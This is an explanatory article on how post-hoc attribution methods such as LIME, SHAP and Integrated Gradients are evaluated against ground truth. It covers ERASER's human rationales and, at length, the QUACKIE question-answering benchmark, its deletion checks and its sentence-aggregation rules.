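# Benchmarks for post-hoc explanation methods: ground truth taken from the task, and public leaderboards

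## Why explanations are hard to check, and where a ground truth can come from

A post-hoc explanation method is a procedure for finding out what an already trained machine-learning model based a prediction on. It usually outputs an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The parts may be the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. Benchmarks for these methods compare attributions with a ground truth, meaning the input parts that a correct explanation should mark as important, known independently of any explanation method. Some benchmarks also keep a public leaderboard, a results table to which other researchers can add their methods.

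A classifier trained on film reviews might label the sentence "I hate this movie" as negative. An attribution for that prediction might give "hate" a score of 0.55, "movie" 0.04, "I" 0.01 and "this" 0.00 (the numbers are invented). Most readers would accept these scores because they know English, even though they know nothing about the classifier. It may have learned that very short reviews tend to be negative, and nobody can read the correct scores off its weights to check.

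### The methods that recur

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed gradient saliency for image classifiers. The method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and ranks pixels by the derivative's magnitude, so a tiny change in a high-ranked pixel would change the score a lot. Each pixel of a colour image has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the method keeps the largest. Keeping the largest is an aggregation rule, which turns the scores of small units into one score for a larger unit.

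Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Integrated Gradients deals with a different fault, which is that the gradient can be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their method starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

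score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all features then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

All three are white-box methods, meaning they need the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a black-box method that only queries the model's outputs. LIME deletes random subsets of words from a text (or greys out patches of an image) and records the model's output for each altered copy. For the film review, the copies would include "I hate movie" and "I movie". LIME then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

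SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in every possible order; a feature's score is the average change in the expected prediction at the moment it enters. With M features, and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, that is

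φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over all sets S that leave out feature i. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so a black-box variant, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values by a linear regression like LIME's with a different weighting of the altered copies.

These methods can disagree even about a model that is fully understood. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half the change to each feature. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

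SHAP values also depend on what "known" means in v(S). Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, while in the data x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. If the unknown features are filled in independently of the known ones (the interventional version), x₁ gets all the credit. If they are filled in with values that fit the known ones (the conditional version), x₂ reveals x₁, and each gets half. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the application calls for attributions that are true to the model (interventional) or to the data (conditional). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks that any paper presenting Shapley attributions name the version it computes, and notes that an earlier catalogue had listed four. Any benchmark that scores SHAP against a ground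 truth favors one version, possibly without its makers noticing.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not the model worked that way. Early researchers could often assess only plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that no ground truth existed for their maps, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged which maps were more visually coherent. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would make the map look better but make it less accurate.

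Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use an example to explain why the confusion matters. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. The judge may discount the explanation if it looks odd, but has no reason to suspect one that is convincing and wrong, and may base a legal decision on it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore be the worst case.

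Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also exclude human-made answer keys, because these reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation method ought to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

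They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will depart from that reasoning for some inputs, and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, which requires something to compare the explanation with.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their explanation method from axioms because they found no test that could separate the effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method. One test they considered scrambles the pixels with the highest attribution and measures how far the class score falls, but the score may fall only because the network was never trained on such images. Another measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box drawn around the object. This penalises a method that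 correctly shows that a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on.

### What determines the label and what the model uses

A ground truth can come from people who annotate the evidence, from a task or dataset built so that the evidence is known in advance, or from interventions, where researchers change the model, its training or its input and observe the effect. All three share the difficulty that "the important parts of the input" can mean either the parts that determine the correct label or the parts that the trained model uses to produce its answer.

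Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on unseen posts, but LIME showed it relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, repeats the exercise with another type of classifier and tests an explanation by deleting words. For one post, the model put the probability of atheism at 0.57, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, a drop that matches the sum of their scores.

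A person asked to mark the evidence for atheism in that post would be unlikely to mark "NNTP", so LIME would fail if it were scored against human marks, even though its explanation of that post exposed a broken classifier.

If a task is built so that the evidence is known, the ground truth does not depend on an annotator's opinion. According to the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German research centre DFKI, comparing an explanation with a reference rationale tests faithfulness if the process that generates the data fixes a single rationale, and plausibility if the rationale comes from human judgement. QUACKIE, which turns question answering into a classification task with known evidence, therefore tests faithfulness. Both kinds of comparison rely on an assumption, also stated in the catalogue entry, that a model with accurate predictions has used the intended evidence.

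The assumption that an accurate model uses the intended evidence can fail even on artificial data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a synthetic image dataset designed so that the evidence was objects in the centre and objects at the edge. A network reached 100% training accuracy on it using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would describe this network correctly but score lower against the designed ground truth. High accuracy shows that a model uses the intended evidence only if the model could not reach the same accuracy another way.

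Several research groups have tried to rule out the other ways a model could solve the task. *AttributionLab* recommends designing the network as well as the data, so that how the network works is known by construction, but acknowledges that testing only on hand-designed networks might be biased. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trains models in which the relative importance of features is known beforehand and compares attributions between pairs of models.

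*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) creates a ground truth by modifying the dataset. Researchers keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a feature to the input that corresponds to the new label. A model that ignores the added feature can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, or half the time when r = 0.5, so any model that beats this ceiling must use the feature. This guarantee covers the trained model and not just the data. However, the labels are now partly artificial, and an explanation method's performance on an added feature may be a poor guide to its performance on ordinary ones.

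### ERASER: evidence marked by people

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows the strengths and limits of human annotation. It combines seven English datasets in which people marked the snippets, or rationales, that support each label. The tasks range from film reviews to fact checking and reports of clinical trials, and the average text length varies by dataset from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Annotators agreed well with one another. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranges from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets for which it is available.

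The benchmark scores explanations in two separate ways. Overlap metrics measure how far the tokens an explanation selects coincide with the tokens people marked. For methods that give every token a score, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the marked tokens come near the top of the ranking. The other scores leave the human marks aside and intervene on the input. Write p(x) for the probability the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale that the explanation selects. Then

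comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when the model's confidence drops after the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is low when the rationale alone nearly restores the original prediction. If the film-review classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.40 without "hate" and 0.90 for "hate" alone, the word has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05. For methods with graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

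They compared gradients and LIME with attention, the weights that many language models compute internally to decide how much each token counts. They added a random baseline, the score of an explanation that orders the tokens at random. These are the results on film reviews and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC, higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
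|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| CoS-E | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| CoS-E | Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| CoS-E | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| CoS-E | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

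Attention agrees best with people on five of the seven datasets, and LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on six. On CoS-E, LIME ranks last among the methods by agreement with people but first by effect on the model. It matches the human marks less well than a random ordering does, yet the words it picks affect the model about three times as much as randomly chosen ones. The random ordering probably scores so high on agreement because annotators marked a large share of each short question.

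The second ranking also has weaknesses. A text with deleted words is unlike anything the model was trained on, and scrambled pixels cause the same problem in images. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a text contains two equally good clues, deleting one may not change the output. A rationale that names the deleted clue then looks worthless. The test is also likely to favor LIME, which computes its scores in the same way, by deleting words and observing the output.

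Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, make two complaints about benchmarks of this type. The first, which follows Jacovi and Goldberg, is that human labels record what a model should do, so a method can rank higher by agreeing with people while misreporting the model. The second is that scores are hard to compare, because ERASER supplies data but no fixed model to explain. When a classifier gets an example wrong, its real reasons will probably differ from the human rationale for the right answer. If the wrong predictions are kept, a better classifier raises the explanation score without any improvement in the explanation method. If they are removed, each classifier leaves a different set of examples, so the methods are no longer tested on the same data. The comparison in the table above avoids this problem because all four rows for a dataset use the same model, but the problem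 arises when a later paper adds a row with its own classifier.

DeYoung and colleagues preferred the name "results board" to "leaderboard", gave no metric priority over the others, and released the test data publicly, partly because they did not regard the choice of metrics as settled.

### More than 400 metrics

Researchers still have not settled on how to evaluate explanations. For the review that accompanies the DFKI catalogue, Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that introduced a metric for explanations, or a variant of one, that needs no human test subjects. Together these contained more than 400 metrics, which the review sorts into 41 groups; earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90. Eighteen groups aim directly at faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, and three more do so in part. Others measure properties such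 as an explanation's length, its stability when the input changes slightly, or the time it takes to compute.

The largest group, with 119 publications, covers comparison with a ground-truth dataset. It includes both human-annotated and synthetic data, so it mixes tests of plausibility with tests of faithfulness. The next largest, with 75, covers tests that use the explanation to decide how to alter the input, as comprehensiveness does. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and the review recommends comparison with a random or naive baseline where none exists. The review did not run the metrics against each other, so it does not show how often they would agree on which method is best.

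In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), Le, Nauta and colleagues examined 17 toolkits that offer metrics for evaluating explanations. They found that only five included datasets with a ground truth, and that results for the same metric were not comparable between toolkits.

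## QUACKIE: turning question answering into a task with known evidence

Rychener and colleagues released QUACKIE in December 2020. It provides both a ground truth and fixed models to explain, so that explanation methods can be compared on the same predictions. QUACKIE builds on extractive question answering, in which a model reads a text and copies out the words that answer a question. Datasets for this task already record where each answer appears. QUACKIE turns the task into a yes-or-no classification of whether the text contains the answer, and treats the sentence containing the answer as the evidence a correct explanation should identify.

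### How the task works

Let Q be a question and C a text. A question-answering model f returns an answer if it finds one in C, and nothing (written ∅) if it does not. QUACKIE keeps the question fixed and builds a classifier whose only input is the text:

g(C) = 1 if f(Q, C) ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

This needs no new training, because any existing question-answering model can serve as f. An explanation method then ranks the sentences of C by how much they contribute to the output 1, and the benchmark checks where the sentence containing the answer ranks.

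Rychener and colleagues illustrate the task with a two-sentence passage about the Normans. In the first sentence, a Norman army invades Dyrrachium in 1185. In the second, Dyrrachium, a naval base on the Adriatic, later falls again to the Byzantines. For the question "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?" the answer is "1185", so g should be 1 and the first sentence is the ground truth. For "Where was Dyrrachium located?" the answer is "the Adriatic", so the ground truth is now the second sentence. The passage doesn't answer "Who attacked Dyrrachium in the 11th century?", so g should be 0.

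QUACKIE uses the sentence containing the answer as ground truth, rather than the answer alone. Rychener and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a text that contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and a question that asks for that capital. The word "Paris" alone does not show that the text answers the question, unless the model uses its own knowledge of geography. The words "capital of France is" do show it, whatever city follows. The full sentence includes both the answer and this evidence. However, sentence-level ground truth makes the benchmark coarse, because it cannot distinguish an attribution that highlights "capital of France is" from one that highlights the full stop. Methods that score tokens also need an aggregation rule to produce sentence scores, and Rychener and colleagues test two, the sum and the maximum.

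QUACKIE scores explanations only for true positives, the cases where the text contains the answer and the classifier outputs 1. A text without an answer has no answer sentence to serve as ground truth, whether or not the classifier is right. If the text has an answer but the classifier outputs 0, the answer sentence is evidence for an output the classifier did not give. The rule makes sense, but it excludes every wrong prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg had asked that explanation methods work on those too.

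A true positive does not require the right answer, since g is 1 for any answer that is not empty. Suppose the model was asked for the date of the Norman attack and replied "Some time later", words from the second sentence. Then g would still be 1, and QUACKIE's ground truth would still be the first sentence. An attribution to the second sentence would describe the model correctly but be scored as wrong.

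### The texts and the two models

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) originally contained 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, highlighting each answer in the text (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). QUACKIE's ground truth therefore rests on human annotations, but the workers marked the answers to questions rather than the words they thought mattered to a model.

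Every question in the first version of SQuAD was meant to have an answer, which would make QUACKIE's yes-or-no task trivial. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. They told crowdworkers to keep each question on the paragraph's topic and to make sure the text contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and also names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The unanswerable question asks for the treaty's name, so the Act is a plausible wrong answer. Without these requirements, a classifier could succeed without using the answer sentence, by checking whether the text shares words with the question or contains any name.

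QUACKIE adds SQuADShifts, four test sets that Miller, Krauth and colleagues introduced in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They repeated the original SQuAD procedure on other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. Every question has an answer in the text.

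Rychener and colleagues chose two publicly available models, both trained on SQuAD 2.0. One is a large RoBERTa model that other developers had trained directly on the yes-or-no task g. The other is a smaller ALBERT model trained on f, to extract answers. For every word, ALBERT outputs the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. Rychener and colleagues use these to compute the probability that the text contains an answer.

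| Test set | Sentences per text | RoBERTa: examples used | RoBERTa: accuracy | ALBERT: examples used | ALBERT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5.32 | 5,597 | 0.82 | 5,066 | 0.79 |
| New Wikipedia | 5.05 | 7,494 | 0.97 | 6,857 | 0.86 |
| New York Times | 5.92 | 9,444 | 0.96 | 8,317 | 0.91 |
| Reddit | 8.81 | 7,882 | 0.88 | 5,121 | 0.56 |
| Amazon | 7.74 | 8,321 | 0.88 | 5,910 | 0.75 |

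The sentence counts are for the examples used with RoBERTa; those for ALBERT differ slightly. The examples are the true positives, minus the few whose question and text together exceed the models' 512-token limit.

Rychener and colleagues take the accuracies, apart from ALBERT's 0.56 on Reddit, as a sign that the predictions are trustworthy. This is weak evidence for the four SQuADShifts sets, which contain no unanswerable questions. A classifier that always output "answerable" would have an accuracy of 1.00 on them.

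SQuAD 2.0 is more informative, because about half of its development set is unanswerable. RoBERTa's accuracy there is 0.82, and its recall, the share of answerable questions that it recognises, is 0.91. With two halves of equal size, it must be right on about 73% of the unanswerable questions, since the average of 91 and 73 is 82. It therefore calls roughly 27% of the unanswerable questions answerable. The same sum for ALBERT, with a recall of 0.82, gives about 24%. (The published figures do not fit together exactly. The 5,597 examples used with RoBERTa are 94% of the 5,928 answerable questions in the development set, not 91%. A recall of 94% would raise the estimate of 27% to 30%.)

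QUACKIE fixes the models to be explained, which solves the comparability problem that Rychener and colleagues had found in ERASER, but only for methods that explain the same model. On Reddit, every method that explains ALBERT is tested on the same 5,121 examples. Methods that explain RoBERTa are tested on 7,882, including many that ALBERT got wrong, so a gap between the two models' columns may come from the examples rather than the models.

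### Does the model have to use the answer sentence?

Rychener and colleagues write that a model that succeeds at the classification "must base its prediction on these rationales". They argue that deleting the answer sentence deletes the answer, so the correct output changes from 1 to 0. This argument covers only the correct label, but they also tested whether the trained model's output changes.

QUACKIE deleted the answer sentence from each text and recorded the change in the probability of "answerable". It then kept only the answer sentence. These two steps correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER.

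| Test set | RoBERTa: without the answer sentence | RoBERTa: answer sentence only | ALBERT: without the answer sentence | ALBERT: answer sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.70 | −0.04 |
| New Wikipedia | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.04 |
| New York Times | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.73 | −0.05 |
| Reddit | −0.54 | −0.18 | −0.63 | −0.04 |
| Amazon | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.62 | −0.05 |

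One sentence out of at least five matters far more than all the others combined. Rychener and colleagues conclude that the answer sentences are necessary and sufficient for the prediction, and that the ground truth is accurate.

The answer sentence is not always necessary for RoBERTa to classify a text as answerable. RoBERTa's average output on the full texts is 1.00, and Rychener and colleagues note that each single change is either 0 or 1. A mean drop of 0.62 on SQuAD therefore means that removing the answer sentence switched the output to "no answer" in about 62% of cases. In the other 38%, RoBERTa still classified the text as answerable, as it did in 46% of cases on Reddit. ALBERT's outputs are more graded, so its mean drop does not translate into a share of cases, but its average probability on SQuAD is still about 0.24 without the answer sentence.

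In some of the 38%, the model may be right not to change its output. If a paragraph gives the same date twice, for example, the question is still answerable after one deletion. Repetition is unlikely to explain all of these cases, because RoBERTa also outputs "answerable" for roughly 27% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote to have no answer.

The deletion test shows that the answer sentence was not necessary in more than a third of the SQuAD cases. This does not prove that RoBERTa ignored the sentence when it was there, because the text may have held a second sufficient clue. But an attribution that ranked another sentence first could be correct, and QUACKIE would mark it as an error. A perfectly faithful explanation method might therefore score below 100%, and the deletion test cannot show how far below.

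When RoBERTa receives only the answer sentence, it still outputs "answerable" in about 97% of SQuAD cases. It also does so in 38% of cases without that sentence, so some of the 97% may reflect a general tendency to output "answerable". Keeping one of the other sentences instead would have measured this tendency, but Rychener and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Deletion tests favour methods that also work by deleting words, such as LIME, and this bias can decide a ranking. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three attribution methods on film reviews and could make any of them come first by changing how the test altered the text (deleting words, replacing them, or blanking out the unimportant ones). QUACKIE uses deletion only to check its key, not to score the methods. The gap between 0.62 and 0.03 is probably too large to depend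 on how the text is altered, but the exact share of unchanged outputs could well depend on it.

### One sentence or several

QUACKIE also assumes that a single sentence is enough to find the answer. Rychener and colleagues support this with a figure of 86.4% from the original SQuAD paper, which is 100% minus the 13.6% of sampled questions that required several sentences. Rajpurkar and colleagues had sampled 192 questions, four from each of the 48 development articles, and labelled by hand the kinds of reasoning each one required. They also judged 6.1% to be ambiguous, because the answer was not unique or they disagreed with it.

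In one QUACKIE example, the question is what collection the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold. The passage first says that the galleries opened in March 2009. A later sentence says that "they" hold the country's biggest national collection of material about live performance. The later sentence contains the answer, but only the earlier one shows what "they" refers to. An explanation that divided the credit between the two sentences would be reasonable, but QUACKIE would accept only the later sentence as evidence.

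Other researchers have since made estimates. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, examined 50 SQuAD questions and judged that 92% of the answerable ones needed only one sentence. Miller and colleagues used the original categories to label 192 examples from SQuAD and 192 from each of their own test sets. They found that 8.9% of the SQuAD questions needed several sentences, compared with 8.3% of those on new Wikipedia articles, 12.0% on Reddit, and 16.7% on both the New York Times and Amazon. The assumption that one sentence is enough therefore holds for roughly 86 to 92% of SQuAD questions and for about 83% in the two worst domains. The samples are small, so the difference between 13.6% and 8.9% for SQuAD amounts to only nine questions.

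These judgements are about what a person needs. Min and colleagues also tested a question-answering model, DCN+, which they trained and evaluated once on whole paragraphs and once on the answer sentence alone. Its F1 score, which measures the word overlap between predicted and correct answers, was 83.1 with whole paragraphs and 85.1 with single sentences, so the answer sentence contains nearly all the information that such a model can use. However, a model trained on single sentences has nothing else to rely on, so the experiment cannot show that a model trained on whole paragraphs, as the models in QUACKIE are, relies on the same sentence.

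QUACKIE's own check, which gives RoBERTa only the answer sentence, is weakest on Reddit and Amazon, where the model's output drops by 0.18 and 0.11, compared with 0.04 on the New York Times. Failures of the single-sentence assumption do not explain this pattern, because questions that need several sentences are as common on the New York Times as on Amazon. Rychener and colleagues suspect that the language of user-written text is the cause. The need for world knowledge is another possible explanation. In Miller and colleagues' labels, about a fifth of the questions on Reddit and Amazon require it to connect the question's wording with the text's, compared with a tenth on the New York Times.

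### Shortcuts in question-answering models

A model that gets the right output without the intended reasoning has learned a shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied three that work on SQuAD:

- position: take the answer from the first sentence
- word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
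- type matching: if the question asks for a date and the text contains only one, take that date

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa models on examples where three shortcuts (position, word matching and type matching) all led to the right answer, then tested them on examples where only one or none did. The models did best where the position shortcut worked. They also did better where word matching or type matching worked than where no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. Because the training examples were chosen so that every shortcut worked, the experiment shows which shortcut is easiest to learn, but not how often an ordinary SQuAD model uses it.

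QUACKIE's ground truth remains valid when a model uses one of these shortcuts, as long as the shortcut leads to the answer sentence. In the passage on Dyrrachium, both position and type matching lead to "1185", because the date is in the first sentence and no other date appears. A model could find it without processing the word "attack", but the first sentence would still be the right evidence because the model took its answer from there. The ground truth only marks where the evidence is, not how the model reasons with it.

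The ground truth fails when the model's cue lies elsewhere, for instance when it judges a text answerable because the passage as a whole resembles the question. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tests for this with 365 SQuAD 2.0 questions, which annotators rewrote so that each shared many words with its passage, whether or not the passage answered it. A model that relies on shared words should do well on the answerable questions and badly on the others. After six passes through the training data, a large RoBERTa model was right on 88.7% of the answerable questions and 74.9% of the unanswerable ones. The smaller version scored 87.1% and 66.9%. An ELECTRA model of similar size, trained directly on the yes-or-no task, scored 90.5% and 54.6%, which is close to guessing on the unanswerable questions.

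Larger models thus depend less on shared words, but even the large RoBERTa classified about a quarter of the unanswerable questions as answerable. That is close to the 27% estimated above for QUACKIE's RoBERTa, which is also large.

One of the rewritten questions, on the same Dyrrachium passage, asks which important naval base of the Adriatic fell to the Normans, and its official label is "no answer". A careful reader might disagree, because a town that "fell again to Byzantine hands" had presumably been in other hands. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 had an answer, so faulty labels account for a small part of what looks like shortcut behavior.

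The cue can also lie in the question. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a classifier on only the questions of SQuAD 2.0 to predict whether each was answerable. Its accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 50% for always giving the same output. A strong model that was also given the text reached 94.1%, well above the 82% and 79% of QUACKIE's models. So the question's wording carries some of the information, though the text carries most of it. QUACKIE keeps the question fixed and accepts only a ranking of the text's sentences, so an explanation cannot indicate that the question's wording determined the prediction.

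Ju and colleagues found a stronger example of neglected evidence in RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about longer texts. They trained a BERT model that reached 65.7% accuracy, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its choice in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. Some of this is due to chance, since there are only four options. Still, the model did not need the question for most of these predictions, although any annotator would call it essential. Ignoring the question is harder in SQuAD 2.0, because its answerable and unanswerable questions refer to the same paragraphs and a model could not separate them without reading the question.

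### Answer location as evidence for newer language models

RoBERTa and ALBERT date from 2019. Current language models usually answer questions about a text in their own words, but researchers who want to know which part of the text an answer came from still use the answer's location as ground truth.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assigns Shapley values to single tokens of the text. One of its tests uses Google queries whose answers annotators had marked on Wikipedia pages. The marked answer serves as the true source, and the paper reports a precision about 3.2% higher than earlier methods. This ground truth suits the method unusually well, because TokenShapley gives a positive score only to tokens identical to the generated one. For the answer "Paris", it can credit "Paris" in the text but never "capital of France is". Rychener and colleagues had rejected the answer as ground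 truth because those surrounding words are the evidence. A method that searches for copies of the answer will agree with the marked answers whether or not the model used them.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests its method on 2,000 paragraphs made of two segments. The first is plausible but irrelevant, and only the second contains the answer, so a good attribution should concentrate its scores on the evidence there. To mark that evidence more finely, the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 which tokens in the second segment were necessary for a correct answer. The division into segments provides ground truth by construction, as in QUACKIE, but the token labels are again opinions about what should matter, this time from other language models.

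Newer models have learned so many facts in training that they can often answer without the text, a difficulty that was minor in 2020. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage from software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in an older version of the pandas library. If the model already learned this fact in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so methods based on deletion give the passage a score near zero.

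To measure the effect, Trinh and colleagues ranked passages by attribution for a model before and after further training on some of the relevant texts. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 for the four methods they tested, where 1 means identical rankings. They regard this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports the answer should count as support whatever the model has memorised. But if attributions should be faithful to what the model relied on, a low score for a memorised passage may be correct, in which case the key is wrong to mark the passage as important. Trinh and colleagues are right, though, that a user who sees the low score cannot tell whether the passage is irrelevant or redundant.

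*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate these cases. It trains linear classifiers on the internal states of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to detect whether an answer came from the text or from the weights. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, and the classifiers also worked well on SQuAD. A benchmark could use such a classifier to keep only the answers that came from the text. A more direct check is to delete the supposed evidence. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) does this with Vicuna and Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. Removing the parts of the text that its attribution method selected greatly changed the probability of the original answer.

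Memorised facts affect QUACKIE's yes-or-no task less than tasks that ask for the answer. A model that has the year 1185 in its weights can give the date without the passage, but it still has to read the passage to determine whether the date is there. SQuAD 2.0 is also still used with newer models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to build 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages and collects the answers of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, including the cases where a model declines to answer. Since g requires only those refusals, researchers could run QUACKIE's task on these models without training a new classifier. They would have to repeat the deletion test for each model, because a model that answers from memory may still answer after the sentence containing the answer is deleted.

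## Scoring on QUACKIE: sum or max, and three metrics

QUACKIE's ground truth is a sentence, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods score tokens, so their results depend on how the token scores are combined into a sentence score. Rychener and colleagues saw arguments for both summing the token scores in each sentence and taking the highest one, so they ran every method both ways. The choice can change which method looks better.

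### How the rules can disagree

In a two-sentence text, the tokens of the answer sentence might score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0, while the four tokens of the other sentence score 0.2 each.

| Rule | Answer sentence | Other sentence | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | Other sentence |
| Max | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer sentence |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |

The attribution is the same in every row, yet it counts as a failure under the sum and a success under the max.

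The sum has a clear meaning for some methods. Integrated Gradients has the completeness property, so a sentence's sum is the share of the total change in output credited to that sentence. SHAP values add up in a similar way. With LIME, the sum estimates how much deleting the whole sentence would lower the output, just as the scores for "Host" and "NNTP" together predicted the effect of deleting both words. A plain gradient describes only tiny changes to the input, so its sum gives neither a sentence's share of the total change nor an estimate of the effect of deleting it.

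Taking the max instead assumes that a sentence matters if it contains one decisive word. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) applies this reasoning to a related task, tracing parts of a generated answer to source documents. There, the max credits a document that contributes strongly to at least one token of the answer, while the average credits one that contributes strongly to the tokens as a whole. Replacing the paper's own aggregation rule with the max lowered results by between 0.69% and 19.16%. The effect of averaging depended on the dataset.

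### Sentence length, cancelling signs and noisy tokens

If most token scores are positive, summing them favors long sentences. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) describes the same problem with TF-IDF, a word weight that is high for words common in one document but rare in others. Ranking sentences by their summed weights put long sentences first simply because they had more words. Dividing the sum by sentence length then favored short sentences.

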